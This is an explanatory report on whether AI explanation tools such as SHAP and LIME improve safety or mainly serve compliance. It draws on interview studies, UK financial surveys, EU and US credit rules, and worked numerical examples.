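# Do AI explanation tools improve safety, or do they mainly serve compliance?

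## What explanation tools are and how they could improve safety

Explanation tools are methods and software that explain why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced an output, or how the system works. A bank may use one to list the inputs that raised a loan applicant's risk score, and a hospital may use one to colour the part of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis. A programmer who writes rules by hand can point to the rule behind any result, but developers now build AI systems with machine learning, which makes explanation tools necessary. Machine learning fits a model, a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, to a large set of examples. The model may contain billions of numbers that mean nothing individually. Engineers call it a black box because they can print every number in it and still be unable to say why it rejected a particular application.

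Research on this problem is older than its current name, explainable AI. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace its growth into a formal field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, launched a programme to fund it, with users' trust as the central aim. Afroogh and colleagues say the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted the same year, made explanation necessary for compliance. Developers wanted help finding faults in their own models. A tool that serves one of these goals may do nothing for the others.

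### Explainability and interpretability

Official bodies define "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting ways. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, uses "explainability" to mean why a model produced an output, such as a recommendation to accept a credit application. It uses "interpretability" to mean how the model's inner workings led to that output. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), written for EU institutions, makes the same distinction. It adds that interpretability typically concerns experts, while explanations of single decisions are for end users.

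The US standards agency, NIST, uses the two terms the other way round. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising, explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Interpretability in this sense is about what an output means to the person who has to act on it, which the other definition barely covers.

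ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a specification from the international standards bodies, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term. Because of this inconsistency, a vendor who promises an "interpretable" system may mean a formula that the buyer can read, or only a plain-language note on what a score means. The European usage matches how engineers sort their tools, because it separates models that people can read from models that need a second method to explain their outputs.

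### Models that people can read

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its rule directly, without a separate explanation tool. EDPS gives the example of a formula for house prices: 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, plus 10,000 for each room, plus 30,000 times a score for the postcode. The formula prices a flat of 80 square metres with three rooms and a postcode score of 2 at 194,000, of which the postcode contributes 60,000. A reader can also see that all 80 square metres together add only 4,000, less than half of what one extra room adds, and question whether that is reasonable.

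Other models of this kind are the decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, and the additive model, which uses a separate curve to calculate each input's contribution and then adds the contributions together. Broniatowski reproduces an additive model for pneumonia patients, with a graph for each input showing how the risk of readmission within 30 days changes with it. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so they could not follow the whole of a tree with four hundred branches.

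### Accounts made after the fact

When a model is too complex to understand directly, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation of it. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour and mostly interests developers and supervisors. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as one refused loan. Many post-hoc methods are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output.

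SHAP is a widely known example. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout. Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk of default from two inputs, an applicant's debt and a missed payment. When neither is known, the expected prediction is the average, 0.10. Knowing only the debt raises it to 0.25, and knowing only the missed payment raises it to 0.20. When both are known, the model's output is 0.45. SHAP divides the 0.35 increase over the average between the two inputs.

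The difficulty is that an input's effect depends on what one already knows. If debt comes first it adds 0.15; if it comes second, after the missed payment, it adds 0.25. SHAP averages over every possible order. Write $F$ for the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ for the expected prediction when one knows only the inputs in the set $S$. The share of input $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

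The bracket is the amount by which the prediction moves when input $i$ joins the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly those inputs come before $i$. With two inputs, every fraction is one half:

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac12(0.25-0.10)+\tfrac12(0.45-0.20)=0.20$$

$$\phi_{\text{missed}}=\tfrac12(0.20-0.10)+\tfrac12(0.45-0.25)=0.15$$

The two shares sum to the full 0.35, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that only one way of dividing the prediction has this property and two others: an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never shrinks when its contribution grows. The proof does not show that this division answers a tester's question. In the example, debt alone adds 0.15 and the missed payment alone adds 0.10, so the remaining 0.10 of the risk appears only when the two occur together. SHAP splits that part equally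 between them, and a reader who sees only 0.20 and 0.15 cannot tell that there is a combined effect.

The formula also takes a lot of computation because it needs a prediction for every subset of the inputs, which is four subsets for two inputs and over a million for twenty. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard (no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows). Practical versions therefore estimate the values, often by assuming that the inputs vary independently and that the model is linear. A lender's data would probably violate the first assumption, because people with heavy debts tend to miss more payments.

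LIME came a year earlier and works by trial and error around a single case. Take an e-mail that a model has classified. LIME makes a large number of altered copies, each with some words deleted at random, and runs them all through the model. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original, and presents the words with the largest coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, write the task as a choice of the formula $g$ that minimises

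$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the complex model, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near that case, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In practice they cap the number of words, since nobody can use a list of thousands.

*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) stresses that LIME's numbers, unlike SHAP's, need not add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. Lundberg and Lee attribute this to settings that LIME's designers chose by judgement, including the measure of closeness, and show that the same regression returns Shapley values under one particular choice of those settings. The EDPS guidance of November 2025 lists both LIME and SHAP as techniques to consider.

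Feature attributions for images are usually saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the pixels. LIME can make one by greying out patches of the picture and measuring how the prediction changes. Grad-CAM, another common method, uses the network's gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a value inside the network changed slightly. EDPS describes a heat map on a chest X-ray that marks the regions behind a diagnosis of pneumonia. The map shows where the evidence was, but not what the model computed from it.

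A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. This is easier for a layperson to use than a list of shares, and it shows what would have changed the decision, which SHAP does not. In the lender's example, the missed payment's 0.15 is a share of the gap in risk between this applicant and the average one, not the amount by which the risk would fall if this applicant had paid on time.

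Language models have brought two further kinds of tool. The first comes from mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by the internal features and computations that produce it. One of its simpler tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activity.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. People can read it as an explanation, but the model generates it the same way as any other text, and that process doesn't guarantee that the text matches the computation behind the answer.

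### True explanations and right answers

That last doubt applies to some degree to every post-hoc method. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, regardless of whether the model's answer is right. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), another NIST publication, likewise distinguishes "explanation accuracy" from "decision accuracy". For example, a model can correctly refuse a loan that would have gone bad, while the explanation cites the applicant's debt when the score actually depended on the postcode. Phillips and colleagues also observe that a system can give an intelligible explanation that is incorrect.

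A short summary of a model can't be perfectly faithful to it. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this and aim for local faithfulness, which means matching the model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained. Afroogh and colleagues object that if a second model matched the first completely, people could use it to understand the first, which would then no longer be a black box. They conclude that any post-hoc account of a true black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Their argument shows that such an account must leave something out, but not that a tester needs the missing part. A partial account may still identify the one input that has gone wrong.

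The fault people most often hope to find with explanation tools is a shortcut, which is a pattern in the data that predicts the right answer in testing but has no reliable link to it in use. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94% of its test messages right. LIME showed that much of this accuracy depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy test could not expose this because the test messages came from the same collection and had the same headers.

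Explanations can also do harm. A plausible reason may make people more likely to accept a wrong AI output, which is called overreliance. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations raised people's acceptance of film recommendations and of other automated systems, and treat this as a benefit. Greater acceptance improves safety only if people accept more of the right outputs without also accepting more of the wrong ones.

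### From an explanation to fewer failures

NIST follows an international standard in defining a safe system as one that should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. This report uses a wider definition because many of the systems that organisations explain are credit and insurance models, where the typical harm is a wrongful refusal or a loss. A tool improves safety if it makes harmful failures in use fewer or less severe, whether the harm is physical, financial or legal. Compliance means meeting a duty set by law, a supervisor, an auditor or a contract, and being able to show it.

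No explanation reduces harm by itself. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which patient ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis, so a model could score well by using them. An explanation tool can protect patients from that model only if the ID number appears in the explanation and someone who reads it recognizes that an ID number isn't medical evidence. The hospital then has to hold back the model, even if that means missing a deadline, and the repaired model has to work on new patients instead of relying on another irrelevant code in the record. The tool also improves safety only if a simpler test would have missed the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that staff would struggle to spot it from the predictions and raw data. They may be right, but a reviewer who read the list of inputs would have found the ID number there.

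This example uses invented figures to show how quickly such a sequence loses faults. It starts with 100 faults, and each share applies to the faults left after the previous step.

| Step | Invented share | Faults left | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault shows in the explanation | 0.6 | 60 | Researchers plant a known fault and check whether the explanation reveals it |
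| A person notices it | 0.5 | 30 | A controlled trial in which nobody tells the testers what to look for |
| The organisation acts | 0.5 | 15 | Change logs, postponed releases, withdrawn models |
| The repair works | 0.8 | 12 | Failure rates on new cases, before and after |
| No cheaper test would have caught it | not set | 12 or fewer | A comparison group that spends the same hours on other tests |

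The product 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.12, so the tool leads to the repair of only 12 faults in 100, even though each of the four shares is at least half. If ordinary tests would have caught half of those 12 anyway, the tool adds only 6 repairs, and any extra harm from overreliance must be subtracted from that benefit. Even an explanation that revealed every fault would raise the 12 only to 20, because people would still overlook half of what it showed and organisations would still shelve half of what people reported.

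Some of this evidence is harder to get than the table suggests. Measuring faithfulness requires knowing what the model really computes, which nobody knows for a black box. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy, and four years later Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still listed the lack of accepted measures among the tools' limitations. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting faults, because they then know the truth, but a planted fault may be cruder than a natural one. A sound experiment also includes models without faults, to count how often the explanation leads to a false alarm. Trials with people should measure how many faults they find or wrong outputs they reject, because their satisfaction with the explanation, or their feeling of having understood, is weak evidence of either.

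Comparing explanation tools with ordinary tests is also complicated because it is unclear which methods count as explanation. ISO/IEC includes error analysis (sorting a model's mistakes to see what they have in common) and ablation (removing a component or an input to see what changes) among its approaches to explainability, but many engineers would call both of them testing. Any claim that explanation tools work better or worse than ordinary tests depends on how these methods are classified.

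A similar sequence applies in everyday use, where the fault is a single wrong output rather than a flaw in the whole model. For example, a doctor may see a heat map beside a model's diagnosis. The patient benefits only if the map looks wrong when the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor notices and overrules the diagnosis, and the doctor's own judgement is better. The organisation has little time to act in such cases, and the main danger is that users rely too much on the model.

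### One tool, two purposes

The same output can serve both safety and compliance. A developer who runs SHAP on a bank's credit model may check its list of influential inputs for one that should not affect the decision, and the bank's compliance staff may file the same list as proof that the bank can account for its decisions. ISO/IEC lists safety and fixing bugs as a goal for developers, and demonstrating legal compliance as a goal for service providers. NIST likewise expects explainable systems to be easier to debug and monitor, as well as to document and audit.

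Safety requires more than compliance often does. Many compliance duties end once someone has produced and recorded an explanation, though some laws also require the stated reasons to be accurate. For the explanation to improve safety, someone must also read it and act on what it shows. Compliance can help with these steps too. A duty to explain may oblige someone to look at a model that nobody would otherwise have examined, and a supervisor's questions may push a bank to act on what its staff found. A compliance motive for using a tool therefore doesn't settle whether the tool prevents harm. Better evidence is how often an organisation changed or withdrew a model because of what an explanation showed.

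There are three competing views of how useful these tools are. The first is that they mainly produce records for supervisors, auditors and customers, and seldom change what a system does. The second is that they find faults that accuracy tests miss, especially shortcuts, so organisations should include them in their safety measures regardless of what the law requires. The third, which Afroogh and colleagues defend, is that effort spent on explaining black boxes would do more good if it went into building models that people can read and checking outputs directly. They grant, however, that the tools are useful for debugging.

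## What organisations use explanation tools for

Evidence on how organisations use explanation tools comes mainly from interviews with people who build AI models and from surveys of financial firms. The interviews suggest that engineers are the main readers of explanations, usually when checking a model before release. The interviews also revealed motives that have little to do with finding faults, such as winning customers or passing an internal audit.

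### Who reads the explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations, in two groups. They asked the larger group, about thirty people, what kinds of explanation their organisations used and who received them. Around half of this group were research scientists or engineers, and a third were executives. Most of their organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most. The interviews can show how such organisations used the tools in 2020, but not how common the tools were.

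Most of the explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug their own models. Staff who knew the field, such as loan officers, came second. Feature attribution was the most common method, usually with Shapley values. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples:

| Use of the model | Explanation method | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
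| Insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Smile detection | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Sentiment of texts | Feature attribution | Quality assurance engineers |
| Access to Medicare | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers |
| Object detection for content moderation | Small changes to the input that make the model fail | Quality assurance engineers |

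Engineers read the explanations in five of the eight cases. Borrowers, patients and people whose reviews a model flagged do not read them in any of the eight.

The engineers looked at the inputs that mattered most to the model and asked whether these made sense to them or to an expert in the field. If the inputs didn't make sense, the model might have learned a shortcut. The safety argument for explanation tools depends on this use, and the interviewees said the tools were good for it. But interviews can't show whether sorting the model's errors would have found the same faults.

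The organisations also had no direct measure of success. Three of the eight compared explanation methods by "completeness" (whether the shares add up, as SHAP's do). The other five used faithfulness, sensitivity to changes in the input, or a mathematical measure of distance. An explanation method can score well on any of these measures without anyone having used it to find a fault.

Many organisations judged an explanation by how closely it matched an expert's intuition. That could defeat the purpose, because a faithful explanation of a model that relies on a shortcut should look wrong to an expert. The organisation can then repair the model or switch to an explanation method whose results look more sensible. Switching is cheaper but leaves the fault in place.

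Disagreement with experts was also one reason organisations kept explanations from the public. Some had an expert check each explanation before a user saw it. Showing explanations to the public was also technically difficult, because some took too long to compute in real time and realistic counterfactuals were hard to find. Some explanations might also let an outsider reconstruct private data from the model.

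In 2020, the people affected by organisations' decisions mostly weren't receiving explanations. This counts against the simplest version of the compliance view, that organisations adopted the tools mainly to meet a legal duty to explain decisions to those people. The tools may still serve compliance in other ways, because an engineer's chart can also end up in the file that an internal auditor or a supervisor reads.

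### Why organisations want them

The second group that Bhatt and colleagues describe had no explanation tools yet. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells such tools, led about twenty interviews with data scientists in technology and finance about their difficulties. Most said they struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs. One had a model with 60 inputs and wondered whether five would be enough. Several worried about drift, a change in the data after a model goes into service. One organisation could measure how far each input had drifted but wanted to know which drifting inputs had much influence on the model.

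Others wanted explanations to give to customers, to answer complaints or to comply with current and expected regulation. Financial firms also wanted them for model risk management, the procedures banks and insurers use to document, validate, monitor and approve their models. Every model they deployed had to pass an internal audit, and data scientists saw explanation as a way to show that a model was sound. The audit could include changing an input slightly to see whether the output jumped, which may reveal that a model is unstable.

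An explanation vendor conducted these interviews, and they record what people hoped for before using the tools, so they are better evidence that people want the tools than that the tools are useful.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), another interview study from the same year, describes a motive that fits neither safety nor compliance. The researchers interviewed 22 practitioners, 17 of them data scientists or machine learning engineers, from 20 companies. They recruited through people they knew in industry and those people's recommendations, looking for participants who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to communicate a model's results. The sample therefore leaves out companies that had never considered interpretability.

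Hong and colleagues divide the people involved into model builders, model "breakers", who test whether a model behaves as it should, and model consumers. Explanations helped these groups compare their ideas of how the model worked, which the interviewees thought was as important for trust between colleagues as for trust in the model. Such trust can help or harm safety, since a convincing explanation can help a breaker persuade a builder that a model isn't ready, or help a builder win approval for a faulty model.

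Manufacturers had commercial reasons as well. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports on 36 interviews with people from Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes, mostly about industrial automation and self-driving vehicles. The six researchers all worked at Siemens. They based their questions on eleven hypotheses, such as "XAI improves AI testing". All eleven favour the tools, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

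Interviewees said that customers had learned more about AI and expected more of it, so suppliers used explainability as one way to set their products apart. Regulation was another reason, although most of it was still to come. The interviewees expected standards and regular audits for AI but disagreed about what auditors would want. Some thought a certifying body would run the system on hidden test data without examining how it worked. Others expected certifiers to require developers to understand their models in depth. Only the second kind of audit would create much demand for explanation tools.

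Decker and colleagues also asked about safety in the engineering sense. Safety engineers usually argue from causes (if this part fails, that will happen), which is hard to do with a model that has learned only correlations. Interviewees said explanation tools could help to identify errors and support safety audits, but could not establish on their own that a system is safe. The study also found that safety engineers didn't know about the tools, but it included only two or three of them (the paper's text and table differ), too few to show how common this was. If it was common, the people responsible for preventing accidents were not using the tools.

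Teams could also use explanations earlier in development, before the usual pre-release check. A team could train a trial model, see which inputs it relied on, and inspect the quality of that data first. Interviewees also mentioned using explanations to look for wrong labels and biased data. But Decker and colleagues concluded that most methods were still designed for data scientists evaluating a finished model, and that uses at other stages were underexplored or unpopular. The data scientists who had told Fiddler Labs about drift were asking for help at one of those stages, after release.

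### How many firms use them

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) shows how widespread explanation tools are in UK finance, which interviews can't do. It reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Of the 118 firms that responded, including 50 UK banks, 75% were using AI, and 81% of those used some method of explanation. Feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, was the most popular at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. Over half used three or more methods.

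SHAP's popularity makes sense given the models these firms ran. The most common type, at 32% of all AI uses, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. It typically works on tables of data, where SHAP can score named inputs such as income and debt.

The 81% is a share of firms, so it gives little indication of how many of their AI systems are explained. Large international banks had a median of 49 AI uses, and a bank with that many could answer yes whether it ran SHAP on one of them or explained all 49. The figure also doesn't separate firms by purpose, so a bank that produces a SHAP chart only to fill a space in its model validation template counts the same as one that uses the chart to look for faults.

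Although the methods were widely used, 46% of firms that were using AI or planned to reported only a "partial understanding" of it, and 34% reported a "complete understanding". The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which made up a third of AI uses. A firm can apply SHAP to a supplier's model if it can feed in altered inputs and read the results, but it can't learn from the SHAP values what data the supplier used for training.

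When the Bank and the FCA asked how firms monitored their models, 88% of firms using AI named accuracy and related scores, such as precision (the share of flagged cases that were real) and recall (the share of real cases that were flagged). Operational efficiency came next at 74%, then robustness and stability at 72%. Explanation was not among these top three measures. This is consistent with the interviews, where people used explanations mostly before release, but it is weak evidence because the question was about metrics, and a firm might study explanations without scoring them.

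### What has changed since 2024

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the next survey in the series. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal briefing, it came out on 26 October with responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. The share of firms using AI rose from 75% to 86%, but part of the rise may come from changes in the mix of firms and in the questions.

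The bigger change is in the kind of AI that firms use. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts generative AI at 56% of reported systems. In 2024, foundation models (large general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots) accounted for 17% of AI uses. Neither legal summary gives a new figure for explanation methods, and the old one may not reflect current practice. Ranking the inputs of a credit model is straightforward, but when a language model drafts a reply to a customer, its inputs are all the words it is given, and ranking them may tell a reviewer very little.

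Firms have also come to depend more on suppliers, which provided 39% of all systems in 2026 and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, meaning most important to the business. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from suppliers. For highly material systems from suppliers, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract, according to Legal 500. Controls were again stronger before release than after it.

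The meaning of "explainability" has changed as the systems have changed. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June meeting of the forum where the Bank and the FCA discuss AI with industry. One of its working groups defined explainability for generative AI by its results, including whether a system behaves as intended. The group proposed human review, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the system fail) and documentation of decisions that an auditor can check. None of these is an explanation tool like SHAP or a saliency map. Firms that report having "explainability" in a 2026 survey may therefore be referring to test reports and sign-off forms.

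The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that validation's traditional focus on how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer tenable, or not fully effective, for complex AI. They wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. The summary also notes that risk teams were cautious about AI, possibly because they lacked expertise and possibly because they wanted to be able to demonstrate compliance comprehensively. The second reason is a compliance motive, but it concerns the approval of AI systems in general, and a risk team could satisfy it with test results as easily as with explanations.

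In a vendor-sponsored survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 63% of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries said they would be willing to use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one (Gibson, 2026, *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*). SAS and Microsoft sell AI software to banks, and the survey report's warning about weak governance suits companies that sell governance products. The question was also hypothetical, and "better performance" could mean fewer bad loans, which this report counts as a safety benefit. The result suggests that most of these leaders don't regard explanation as indispensable to preventing harm, but it isn't evidence that they care little about harm.

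The FCA has found firms relying too much on explanation. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work, its contact with industry and its testing schemes. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA lists better explainability among the good practices but criticises firms that give consumers technical explanations they can't understand, or that explain how a model works without showing that customers get good outcomes.

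## The case that explanation tools mainly serve compliance

A firm can meet many of the rules on explanation by explaining how its model works, without showing what happens to its customers. People who think explanation tools mainly serve compliance argue that laws and supervisors create most of the demand for explanations. They add that an explanation can satisfy these requirements even if nobody has tested whether it describes the model accurately or prevents any harm. They conclude that organisations buy the tools for the records they produce, because an auditor will ask to see those records but won't ask how many faults they helped anyone repair.

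The argument holds even if firms act in good faith and the tools are sometimes useful. A compliance officer with a fixed budget may care about customers and still buy the tool that fills in the form, because a missing form brings a penalty and an undiscovered fault may not. Supporters of this view can accept that an engineer once found a bad input with SHAP, and reply that the firm would have bought SHAP charts anyway and would keep producing them even if they never revealed another bad input.

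This argument depends mostly on the claim that untested explanations satisfy the rules as written and enforced. If the rules required someone to check explanations against the model, even a firm that only wanted to comply would have checked explanations.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles the person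 to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The regulation doesn't define that phrase. The leading ruling on its meaning is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, pleaded trade secrecy and lost in 2019. By then it had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally.

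CK then asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, to make the company comply. The city refused because it considered the company's explanation sufficient, although the company had added nothing since losing the case. Yet the court that heard CK's appeal saw clear signs that the explanation the city had accepted was false. The information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the original refusal showed that she couldn't be trusted to pay €10 a month.

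This strongly supports the compliance view, but the EU's judges then set a stricter standard. They held that the company must explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, even if the model is complex. It must also account for any difference between the result it gave her and the real one. Neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

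The standard requires a true explanation, but CK has little way to check whether she received one. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the company disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The company would also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could see whether the same rule had produced them. The EU's judges did not adopt that list as a minimum. They held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the protected material to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. An outsider therefore tests the explanation only if a dispute reaches an authority or court. CK's dispute took more than five years from the 2019 judgment to the ruling, which sent the case back to Vienna.

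The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, points out. The dates below follow *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July law that amends the Act.

| Article | Duty | What could plausibly meet it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
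| 13 | Providers make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it properly | Instructions for use that include a guide to reading the scores | 2 December 2027 for credit and other stand-alone uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 14 | Providers design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | A review screen, a stop control and guidance for trained reviewers | The same dates |
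| 86 | The organisation using the system explains its role in a decision, and the main elements of that decision, to the person affected | A letter in plain language | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

The third column is an interpretation, because the technical standards that would define what is enough to comply are late. The European Union gives that delay as one reason for amending the Act.

Article 86 reaches further than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions in which a human took part, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous compliance guide. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed parts, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. It may still cover almost nothing, because it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027.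 The amended Act also exempts systems already in use on that date unless their designs change significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that launched a credit model in November 2027 and didn't significantly change its design could probably avoid all three articles.

None of the three articles requires anyone to measure faithfulness. The Act does not entirely separate explanation from safety testing, though someone who holds the compliance view could argue that it does, because it covers risk management in Article 9 and accuracy and robustness in Article 15. The stated purpose of human oversight in Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a person who can't interpret an output can't tell when to override it. Under the July amendments, the EU's AI Office can also order the operators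 it directly supervises to explain their systems, and can fine them for misleading answers.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law on refused credit is older and more specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant an adverse action notice, which states the specific principal reasons or explains how to get them. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, and telling applicants only that they failed the lender's scoring system isn't enough. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

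A lender with a machine learning model has to turn numbers into those reasons, and can do it in five steps:

1. Choose a group of applicants to compare the refused person with.
2. Run SHAP to find how far each input moved this person's score from the group's average.
3. Add together the inputs that concern the same matter.
4. Discard whatever helped the applicant and rank the rest.
5. Look up the top four in a table that pairs inputs with standard phrases, such as "length of credit history", and print them.

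The choice of comparison group can change the letter. Take an invented lender whose model adds up risk points for six inputs and refuses anyone with more than 65. For a model that only adds, and with SHAP's usual assumption that inputs vary independently, the formula for Shapley values reduces to

$$\phi_i = p_i(x_i)-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{z\in G}p_i(z_i)$$

where $p_i(x_i)$ is the number of points the applicant gets for input $i$ and $G$ is the comparison group. Each input's share is simply the applicant's points minus the group's average.

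| Input | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those just approved | Gap to all applicants | Gap to those just approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 30 | 12 | 26 | 18 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 22 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Length of credit history | 18 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Recent applications for credit | 14 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Debt relative to income | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
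| Time in current job | 5 | 7 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 105 | 60 | 62 | 45 | 43 |

Compared with all applicants, this person has four main problems, which are card balances, missed payments, a short credit history and recent applications, in that order. If the comparison is instead with applicants the lender barely approved, debt relative to income replaces card balances on the list. The commentary on Regulation B allows both comparisons, so the lender could send either letter. Both would be faithful to the model, since SHAP's numbers are exact here.

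The order of the reasons also depends on how the lender groups the model's inputs. Suppose the model recorded missed payments as three separate inputs, with gaps of 5, 4 and 4 points to the just-approved group. Unless the lender added the gaps together before ranking the reasons, missed payments would fall from first place to fourth in the second letter.

The reasons may not show the applicant how to get the loan either. If this person matched the just-approved group on all four reasons in the second letter, the score would fall by 39 points to 66, and the lender would still refuse. The lender can also send either letter without anyone asking whether card balances should count for 30 points.

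The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, once asked for more than this. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that using complex algorithms didn't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. It warned in a footnote that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In a later circular, 2023-03, it told lenders not to pick a reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

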